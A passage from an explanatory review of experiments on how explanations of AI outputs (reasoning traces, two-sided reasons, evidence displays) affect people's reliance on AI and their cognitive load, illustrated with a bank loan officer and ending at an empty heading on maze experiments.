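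The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Three other groups saw the answer along with either the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, or a paragraph another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. For the loan, a two-sided explanation might list the savings on one side and the missed payments on the other.

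The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. We can use these two rates to calculate the gap between them, as well as d′ (how well people told right answers from wrong ones) and c (their tendency to accept answers, where lower means readier to accept).

| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
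| One-sided reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided reasons | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with two-sided reasons and with the full trace, and somewhat better with any explanation than with none. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided reasons improved this ability. The full trace also made people readier to accept answers than they were without an explanation, while two-sided reasons didn't.

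People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation (54.0 and 54.2 percent), and accepted right answers much more often. The paper also describes traces as persuading people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, which does not fit these results. Only the one-sided reasons raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

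The experiment is weak evidence for any ranking of the four explanations, including one that ranks the trace and two-sided reasons as equal. With 25 people and four wrong answers each, a condition has only about 100 error trials. Even if every answer were independent, the difference between two gaps in the table would have a margin of error of about 18 points, and the largest difference is 14.8. The paper reports no significance tests. If two-sided reasons really lower acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent, a study would need roughly 240 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers.

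People found 56.5 percent of the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7 percent of the answers that came with these traces and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent of the answers but judged 66.7 percent correctly. A confusing trace may have served as a warning, because most of the answers that came with one were wrong. A summary that tidies up the confusion could remove that warning, though the experiment was too small to test this.

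Participants gave one-sided reasons the highest ratings. In 83 percent of responses, they called these reasons helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written the reasons after the AI answered, so they could not have described how the AI reached its answer.

### Showing the case against the answer

A two-sided explanation includes objections even when the answer is right, so readers may learn to ignore the objections. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether it is better to show objections only to people who trust the AI too much. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with 30 cases per person. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, decided again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

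Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write counter-explanations, which defended the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Showing these only when trust was above 8 reduced overreliance in high-trust cases by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task. Showing them every time helped less. With an AI that overstated its confidence, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw them. Similarly, supporting explanations reduced underreliance when people saw them only when their trust was low, and helped less when people saw them every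 time.

The groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The objections may also have worked partly by slowing people down, since a ten-second pause without new information reduced overreliance too. A bank would also have difficulty tracking how much its loan officers trust the AI, because the researchers measured trust by asking people after every case and could not predict it well from behaviour alone. Loan officers also get feedback much later, so their trust may change more slowly than it did in this experiment.

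### Puzzles and logic questions

Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve, which limits what any explanation could do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks that differ in how easily a reader can use a written argument.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people pick the shape that completes a grid. In a staged study with 27 students, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. The researchers analysed 206 cases in which the student and the AI had disagreed at first. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7 percent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. In a second study with 100 students, showing written explanations, heatmaps of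 the important regions or the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer alone.

The staged study can't show whether heatmaps or written explanations are better for such puzzles, because the two came from different models. A network trained on these puzzles supplied the heatmaps and the accompanying answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles, supplied the written explanations and their answers. Students heard that the AI was about 76 percent accurate, a figure that combined the two models.

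The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT law school test. 80 students answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 percent of the time, less than the 60 percent they would have scored by copying it. Those who also read reasons written by a language model were right 72.5 percent of the time, and did better than students who saw the AI's probabilities or reasons written by experts.

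Greater acceptance alone can't explain this improvement, because a student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60 percent. To reach 72.5 percent, the group must have correctly answered at least 31 percent of the questions the AI got wrong (12.5 of 40 percentage points). The groups were small, but the difference of 24 points is large enough to remain significant if each student's answers correlate at 0.1. The result for recovery from the AI's errors is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for both recovery and overall accuracy. Two different outcomes would rarely produce the same value, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake.

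Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations gave crowd workers no significant advantage over the AI's confidence score on questions from the same test. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students and paid them 10 shekels per correct answer. They also found expert-written reasons less helpful than model-written ones, and a researcher wrote the explanations that Bansal and colleagues used. The confidence scores may also have been less useful to Cohen and colleagues' students, since the language model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

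Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit logic questions because both consist of language, while people have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Another reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it, so a motivated student can compare each step with the text. A reader can't check a loan forecast against the loan file in this way.

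### The layout of the reasoning

The layout of a chain of reasoning may affect how well users can check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants, using arithmetic, factual and logic problems. GPT-5 solved every problem correctly in all six formats. The researchers then inserted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the texts and asked participants to find it.

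In the table, a false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct text.

| Format | What the reader sees | Chose it as favourite | False alarms | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer without step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought | A plain sequence of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Self-consistency | One chain, with the share of other attempts that reached the same answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
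| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The favourite format, Plan-and-Solve, was not the best for finding errors, as Lim and colleagues emphasise, but it beat the plain chain of thought by only 13 votes to 11. People also rated the plain chain highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it, so their opinions of it matched its results fairly well.

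The difference in locating errors between the plain chain and Plan-and-Solve is large enough to take seriously. The differences in false alarms are not, because each participant judged each format only once in this task, and only some of those texts were correct. The difference between 7.7 and 20.8 percent therefore reflects the answers of only a few people. The researchers also had to place a separate error in each format, and an error in a plan may be harder to spot than one in a calculation, regardless of the format.

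Headings and plans did little to help people see which steps mattered. When the researchers asked which step led most directly to the answer, participants agreed with each other only modestly in every format. Explicit plans made it somewhat easier to notice where the reasoning changed direction, but even in the best format, more than a third of responses identified no change.

The experiment measured whether people could find a mistake in the text, which is a different skill from deciding whether to accept the answer. A reader can find no mistake in the reasoning and still accept a wrong answer if the reasoning starts from something the reader can't verify. For example, a plain list of steps is a sensible default for a loan officer who wants to check how the AI calculated the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, but it would not show her that the income on the form is false.

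### Evidence beside the answer

Warren and colleagues tested a more direct way to help people check an AI's verdicts. They asked 208 people to judge verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents on which it had based the verdict. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's certainty that pointed out where the documents conflicted.

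| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. People reported using the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and all but three of the 208 opened at least one document. That share is far larger than the share who clicked on links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the documents opened inside the same screen.

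Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The study was large enough to detect a big increase in overreliance but could have missed a rise of several percentage points. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

The last column shows that people who read an explanation opened fewer documents, so the explanation partly replaced checking. This saves time when the explanation reports the documents accurately, but when it doesn't, readers need the documents they skipped. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less.

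Participants could not check the quality of the evidence because the researchers removed the names of the sources and described all of them as reasonably reliable. Some participants judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics, which a misleading document can also contain. A bank can avoid this problem by showing the officer the actual payment record, with its origin and date.

### Agreement that proves little

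Another way to explain a language model's answer is to show what it concluded from each part of the evidence. The bank could run the model once on the application form and once on the applicant's account statements, then show the officer both results next to the combined forecast. She might reasonably expect disagreement between the two results to be a warning.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea with 240 people who judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed.

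| Separate assessments | Followed right verdicts: hidden → shown | Followed wrong verdicts: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 62.5% → 75.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 53.8% → 53.3% |

Seeing the two assessments agree made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, and shrank the gap in acceptance between them from 8.3 to 5.0 points. Seeing the assessments disagree changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

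Agreement was uninformative by design, and participants could not learn this because they never found out which verdicts were right. In a real system, disagreement might predict errors, and people might use it better if the screen showed this. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction inside an explanation gave readers a specific reason to doubt the answer, whereas participants here had to work out which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong.

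### The loss of "I don't know"

Most of these experiments made people accept or reject an answer, but at work an officer can also put a file aside and ask for more documents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong.

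In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6 percent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Without payment for accuracy, people who had no AI answered 27.5 percent of all questions correctly, compared with only 9.2 percent for people with AI. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they could have found themselves, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with AI.

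Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second of these, people with AI declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent. They still answered 76 percent wrong and lost an average of 36 cents over six questions. People without AI declined 41 percent of the questions and lost only about 3 cents.

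Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is equally strong when the AI is usually right. In that case, it would often make sense to decline less. The AI also gave brief answers, so the experiments show the effect of having an answer at all, and longer reasons might strengthen or weaken it. People can still hold back in some settings. In Warren and colleagues' study, they chose to do more research for 64 percent of the wrong verdicts, but that choice was one of two buttons on the screen and the documents were one click away.

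### Choosing a form

When the user can check the answer, the most useful explanation makes checking faster. For a factual claim, it shows the relevant passage from a reliable document on the same screen, because few people follow links. For a calculation or a logical argument, it lists plain steps in order, which the user can compare with the original question. A paragraph that only defends the answer is a poor substitute for either, since people may read it instead of the evidence.

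No written explanation has a strong record when the user can't check the answer. The choice between a full trace and two-sided reasons then depends mostly on which mistakes are more harmful. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and people accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found, people shown the trace reject 20 right answers and accept 10.8 wrong ones. People shown two-sided reasons reject 25.8 right answers and accept 9.4 wrong ones. Two-sided reasons therefore prevent 1.4 acceptances of wrong answers but add 5.8 rejections of right ones, so they are better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

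This threshold is a rough guide, because the rates come from small groups and people may behave differently when the AI is right more often. It also doesn't include the time people need to read a trace. If an AI is usually right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, people who can't check its answers would do best to accept all of them. In the example, accepting every answer would give 80 correct decisions, compared with 69 with the trace and 65 with two-sided reasons.

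A loan forecast combines both situations. The officer can check a claim about missed payments, so the screen should show the payment record beside it. She can't check whether the applicant will default, so the reasons for that judgement should include the best argument against it when a mistake would be expensive. If tests show that the model's confidence predicts its errors, the wording of the reasons should match that confidence. The screen should also have a button for requesting more documents, as prominent as the buttons for approving and refusing the loan.

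## Measuring the mental effort an explanation takes

Payment records, confidence scores and arguments on both sides of a forecast can all help a loan officer, but reading them takes working memory and attention. This demand is called cognitive load. Some measures of it require only the explanation itself, while others require hours of testing with users.

### Three kinds of load

Cognitive load theory comes from educational psychology, where John Sweller and others studied how the design of learning materials affects learning, given the limits of working memory. The theory originally distinguished three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, such as weighing a new job against good savings. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as a chart whose labels are on another page. Germane load is effort that builds understanding, such as working out why the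 AI misjudges seasonal workers. Sweller later stopped treating germane load as a separate kind and described it as the working memory people devote to intrinsic load.

The three kinds of effort are hard to measure separately because nearly every measure captures only their total. If a new explanation adds twenty seconds to each application, the officer may be struggling with the layout, or she may be learning something useful about the AI. The mix also depends on the reader. A ratio of debt to income takes a trainee some thought, but an experienced officer understands it immediately.

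Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one source of load at a time. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people draft emails, shop on a mock website or solve a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of one task, a version designed to be harder and a version with poorer presentation. In the harder email task, for instance, people had to pick out more details from an attachment, while in the poorly presented one the attachment was a wall of text with irrelevant anecdotes. Both changes increased the load people reported in all three tasks.

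Even this experiment does not cleanly separate the two kinds of load. The chatbot in the "harder" version inserted advertisements and kept changing the numbers people needed to open files, which seems more like bad design than a harder mystery.

### Counting the parts of an explanation

The easiest measures to take don't involve users. For a set of rules, we can count the lines, the terms in each line and how often a term recurs. The complexity formulas that Subhash and colleagues surveyed are mostly counts of this sort.

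Another option is to count cognitive chunks, pieces of information that a person handles as one unit. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who sees CIA, FBI and NSA. The psychologist George Miller famously argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. In a set of rules, each newly defined concept counts as a chunk. The bank could define one like this:

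- "Stretched" means two or more missed payments, or a loan above 40 percent of yearly income.
- If an applicant is stretched and has been in the job for less than a year, forecast default.

It could also leave out the name and write the whole condition into the second rule.

Two sets of experiments measured how many seconds each kind of complexity adds. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants checked whether a meal or medicine recommended for an alien followed from a set of rules. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the 452 who passed a practice test and did not pause for too long. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed 367 of them. The 2019 experiments added two tasks, predicting the recommendation and deciding whether a change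 in the alien's situation would make a difference.

The table shows the extra seconds people took to reach a correct answer, with meals first and medicines second.

| Change to the rules | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them into the rules | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
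| One more repetition of a term | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms, whose effect was not statistically significant in 2019. The exact delays in seconds are less reliable, since an extra line took about three times as long in 2018 as in 2019. In the 2019 paper, Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and terms had a significant effect only for meals, but the figures in their table indicate that it was medicines.

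The researchers had expected named concepts to save time. Names may have slowed people down because each definition added a line to find and read. Each question was also about a new alien with its own rules, so participants had little chance to get used to a name. An officer who sees "stretched" every day would probably learn to treat it as a single item, so these results are weak evidence against good labels.

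Complexity affected accuracy much less than time, and had no significant effect on accuracy in 2019. This is partly because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who did badly during practice. The type of question also affected both. In 2019, judging the effect of a change took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A bank that wants officers to reason about changes to an application should therefore expect this to take them more effort, even if the explanation stays the same.

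Counts ignore what the reader knows, so "latent factor 3" counts as no more complex than "missed payments".

### Counting chunks in charts

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, applied the idea of chunks to charts. They started from generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. In a loan model, one curve might show how the forecast changes with income and another how it changes with savings. These models can be accurate, but their wavy curves are hard to read. A sparse linear model is easier because it uses only a few features and gives each a single weight, but it is less accurate. COGAM produces models in between by smoothing some curves, replacing others with bars and dropping the least useful features.

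To estimate the load, Abdul and colleagues count the sections of each curve between its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. Straight lines and bars get their own weights:

load = chunks in curves + α × number of straight lines + β × number of bars

The researchers estimated α and β from the time people took to read and memorise each kind of chart.

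Suppose the bank's model has curves with four chunks for time in the job, three for income, two for savings and one for missed payments. Its load is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. COGAM might smooth the first curve to two chunks, keep the income curve and turn the other two into bars. If β is 0.5, the load falls to 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6. The designer can then check how much accuracy the simpler model loses.

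Abdul and colleagues tested the method in simulations with four datasets and then with 398 users. They found that it could reduce load without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without increasing load. The user study measured reading speed and, according to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases.

In this formula, a feature left out of the charts adds no load. This is harmless if the bank uses the simplified model to make its forecasts, because the omitted feature then has no effect on them. But if the charts describe a separate model, leaving out the 20 points for Monday applications would lower the measured load and hide the defect. A defect that affects few applications would be especially easy to leave out, because removing it would barely change the charts' accuracy.

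*Incremental XAI* (2024) makes a different objection, that COGAM optimises one explanation at a time and neglects people's ability to build up knowledge. For example, an officer who learned the income curve last week does not have to relearn it today.

### Reading time, errors and second tasks

Reading time is the easiest behaviour to record, since software can log it without interrupting the officer. But a short time may mean she skipped the explanation, and a long one may mean she was checking it carefully or doing something else. In the experiments on aliens, the researchers had to exclude people who spent more than five or ten minutes on one question.

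Counting errors also leaves much of the effort unmeasured. Kuo and colleagues point out that people can keep their error rate low by working harder, so equal accuracy doesn't mean equal load. This fits the results on rules, where people usually took longer instead of making more mistakes.

A third approach is to give people a second task. While reading the explanation, the officer might press a key whenever she hears a tone. If she reacts more slowly than with another explanation, this one is probably taking more of her attention. But listening for the tone also adds load, so she is working under more strain than usual.

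### The NASA questionnaire

The most common method is to ask people how hard the task was. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 after studying tasks ranging from laboratory experiments to flying an aircraft. Nearly a tenth of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on how people use computers, used NASA-TLX.

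The full procedure has two parts. The officer rates her experience on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. She also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she chooses a scale is its weight. Suppose that after a batch of applications, she answers as follows:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
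| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 905 |

Her weighted score is 905 / 15 = 60.3. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain mean, called the raw score, which for her is 270 / 6 = 45. The weighted score is higher because mental demand has a weight of five and physical demand has a weight of zero.

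The performance scale runs from good to poor, which makes it easy to misread. A rating of 30 means she thinks she did fairly well. If she misread the scale and entered 70, her raw score would rise to 51.7 and her weighted score to 65.7.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, measured the load that the NASA-TLX questionnaire itself places on participants. Participants answered a question about a chart and rated that task with one of three versions of NASA-TLX. They then used the full version to rate the experience of completing the first questionnaire. Only 20 people finished, seven of whom had started with the full version and ten with the raw version.

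The seven people's ratings of the chart task gave a raw score of 51.8 and a weighted score of 65.3. The other group's raw score was 50. Someone who compared 65.3 with 50 would conclude that the first group had a much harder task, although both groups did the same task. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also criticise visualisation researchers who drop the physical scale or report a few scales separately, because this makes their results hard to compare with other studies.

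They recommend the full version because the weights show what each person found demanding. However, it took a median of 156 seconds instead of 81 and caused more frustration. Hart's own review of 29 comparisons found the raw version more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. The raw version seems good enough for comparing two explanations, as long as every group uses it and the researchers publish all six ratings.

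A NASA-TLX score covers the whole task, so the bank can't tell from a score of 45 how much of the officer's effort went into the explanation. She might have scored 50 without the explanation. Her score also depends on which applications she saw. In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano found that people reported lower load when the AI's confidence was high than when it was low. A fair test therefore uses the same applications with and without the explanation.

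Researchers can also measure pupil size, heart activity or brain signals, which don't rely on people's opinions of their own effort. These methods need special equipment, and Kuo and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on which signals are most reliable. Pupils also widen when a screen gets darker, so the effect of a new layout could be mistaken for a change in mental effort. For most banks, a questionnaire and a record of reading times would be more practical.

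### Comparing types of explanation

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, found only 17 relevant papers among the 2,814 a search returned. Only five of the 17 had tested explanations with people, and most of those five had compared a single type of explanation with none. Herm therefore compared five types with 271 prospective physicians, who worked with X-ray images from a COVID-19 task.

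Herm compared five types of explanation. Three explained a single output: feature attributions, counterfactuals and reasons why the AI had not given a different answer. The other two, which Herm classed as global, were an overview of how the model worked and a set of similar cases. The type of explanation strongly affected mental effort, performance and time. Explanations of single outputs scored best on mental efficiency, a combined measure that is higher when people perform well, quickly and with little effort.

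A simpler version of this score, which leaves out time, shows how such a combination can mislead:

efficiency = (performance − mental effort) / √2

Performance and effort are both measured in standard deviations from the average. An explanation scores 0.71 if it improves performance by one standard deviation and leaves effort at the average. It gets the same score if it lowers effort by one standard deviation and leaves performance at the average, even though it doesn't improve people's decisions. Officers who just copied an accurate AI could score very well, so a bank should look at performance and effort separately.

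Scores for a single task can also make an explanation of the whole model look more demanding than it is over many tasks. Suppose an overview takes five minutes to learn, while an explanation of each forecast takes 20 seconds. After 15 applications, both have taken the same time, and from then on the overview takes less total time if the officer remembers it.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce mental effort. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites one paper that argues any form of explanation can reduce effort and another that found no significant difference between explanations and AI advice alone. Both could be right for different tasks, since an explanation adds something to read but can save people from working out the same information themselves.

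### Reading a language model's reasoning

Reasoning traces from language models can be much longer than any of these explanations. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about overlapping events, such as where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. Each person saw five questions with their answers and one type of text:

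- the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1
- a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini, which had instructions to use fewer than 100 words
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the trace and the answer
- a short, correct derivation that a program built by naming the type of overlap and the relevant fact

Participants rated the texts from 1 to 5. On the last three rows, lower is better.

| Question | Full trace | Summary | Explanation | Short derivation |
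|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found the full traces by far the most demanding. Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on the different texts, three of them answered most accurately after training on the full traces. The short derivations, which people rated most helpful, generally gave the worst results in training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should generate explanations for users separately from the traces they use for training.

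The differences in load are large, but some of the statistics are questionable. The paper reports the ratings as medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are more likely averages. The companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), compares the full traces with the short derivations. Its test statistics for effort and frustration are almost identical (176 and 176.5), but the p-values are 0.00013 and 0.013. With groups of the same size, the p-values should be much closer, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

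The researchers used only three of the six NASA-TLX scales and replaced the 0 to 100 range with a five-point scale, so these ratings can't be compared directly with other NASA-TLX scores. Participants also had no decision to make, and the summaries and explanations came from traces that had led to correct answers. The results are good evidence that full traces are tiring to read, but they can't show whether people would catch more mistakes with a summary. In Palod and colleagues' experiment on entrance exam problems, people who saw full traces told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who saw summaries.

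A tiring explanation may also affect the decision that follows. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a choice. In the simple conversation, the chatbot asked questions such as whether they liked pop music. In the complex one, it described musicians by comparing them with each other, so people had to remember the first two to understand the fourth.

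People reported higher mental demand after the complex conversation. In some choices, they were also more affected by the wording of the options or more inclined to stick with the option the chatbot presented as the current one. If the bank's screen presents the AI's forecast as the default, a demanding explanation might make officers more likely to accept it. The study did not include AI forecasts, but a bank could test this by measuring both what officers decide and how hard they found the explanation to read.

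### Forecasting load with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues propose forecasting workload before people attempt a task. They gave the email, shopping and chatbot tasks to agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them for NASA-TLX ratings. The agents either only read the materials or carried out the task, and they answered either as an AI estimating a person's workload or as if they were a person. The most accurate forecasts came from agents that did the task and answered as if they were a person.

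These agents' ratings correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.834, but this figure overstates the forecasts' accuracy. For each task, it compares 54 averages, one for each of six scales in each of nine scenarios. An agent could therefore raise its correlation just by knowing that office tasks are more mentally than physically demanding, without knowing which scenario was harder.

The table shows the raw scores on the usual scale from 0 to 100, calculated from the totals Kuo and colleagues report.

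| Task | Who gave the ratings | Basic | Harder | Poorly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Emails | Agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Shopping | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Shopping | Agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents correctly forecast that both changes would add load, but their scores for the two text-based tasks were far too low. They also ranked the two changes in the wrong order for emails and shopping. The email error may not mean much, because the difference between people's ratings was small enough that it could be chance. The shopping error is more serious, because people found the poorly presented website clearly worse than the harder one. The agents' comments didn't mention that product names appeared only when the user moved the cursor over them.

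Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by rescaling the agents' scores to match people's. However, the researchers appear to have tested this correction on the same ratings they fitted it to, so it may work less well on a new task. Using a different model might not help. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also ranked the two changes in the opposite order to people when the researchers repeated the email experiment with them.

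Pilli and Nallur had somewhat more success with a different kind of forecast, in which language models predicted each person's choice from their demographic details and conversation. Accuracy varied between the choices, but the models reproduced the overall pattern in which load strengthened the biases. The GPT-4 models did better than GPT-5, so newer models don't necessarily predict people's choices better.

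Neither experiment tested explanations of AI outputs. Kuo and colleagues consider their method better for comparing a design with its earlier version than for comparing two different additions to it. A bank could therefore use agents to check whether a new paragraph is likely to make its screen more demanding. To choose between a list of similar borrowers and written reasons, it would still need to test both with loan officers.

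## Deciding how much effort to ask of users

An explanation can score well on mental effort because hardly anyone reads it. If the bank adds the line "Main reason: missed payments" to a forecast, the loan officer can read it at a glance and accept the forecast without opening the file. Reading the payment record takes longer, but she might discover that the missed payments were a clerical error. The bank therefore has to decide how much effort to ask of officers and how to make them willing to make it.

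### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or they can work to check it or find their own. They weigh the effort and benefits of each option, often without noticing. Overreliance should therefore fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

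In its simplest form, checking pays if

error rate × share of errors caught × value of catching one > effort of checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases, checking catches 60 percent of its errors, and each caught error is worth $1. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.6 × $1 = 12 cents per case, so checking is worthwhile only if the user values the effort it takes at less than 12 cents. The table applies this rule to four invented situations.

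| Situation | Expected gain | Effort without explanation | Effort with explanation | Does the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 12¢ | 3¢ | 3¢ | Yes, either way |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 12¢ | 40¢ | 8¢ | Only with the explanation |
| Hard task, confusing explanation | 12¢ | 40¢ | 35¢ | No, either way |
| Hard task, caught error worth $5 | 60¢ | 40¢ | 8¢ | Yes, either way |

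An explanation changes the user's choice only in the second row, where the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

The rule leaves out the right answers that people reject when they check. If people reject 5 percent of the AI's right answers, and each rejection also costs $1, the expected gain falls by 0.8 × 0.05 × $1 = 4 cents, to 8 cents.

Users' behaviour depends on what they themselves gain. A bad loan may cost the bank thousands of dollars, but a loan officer with a fixed salary and a long queue of files may gain little by preventing it. Her behaviour also depends on how often she thinks the AI is wrong, which may differ from how often it is.

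### The maze experiments

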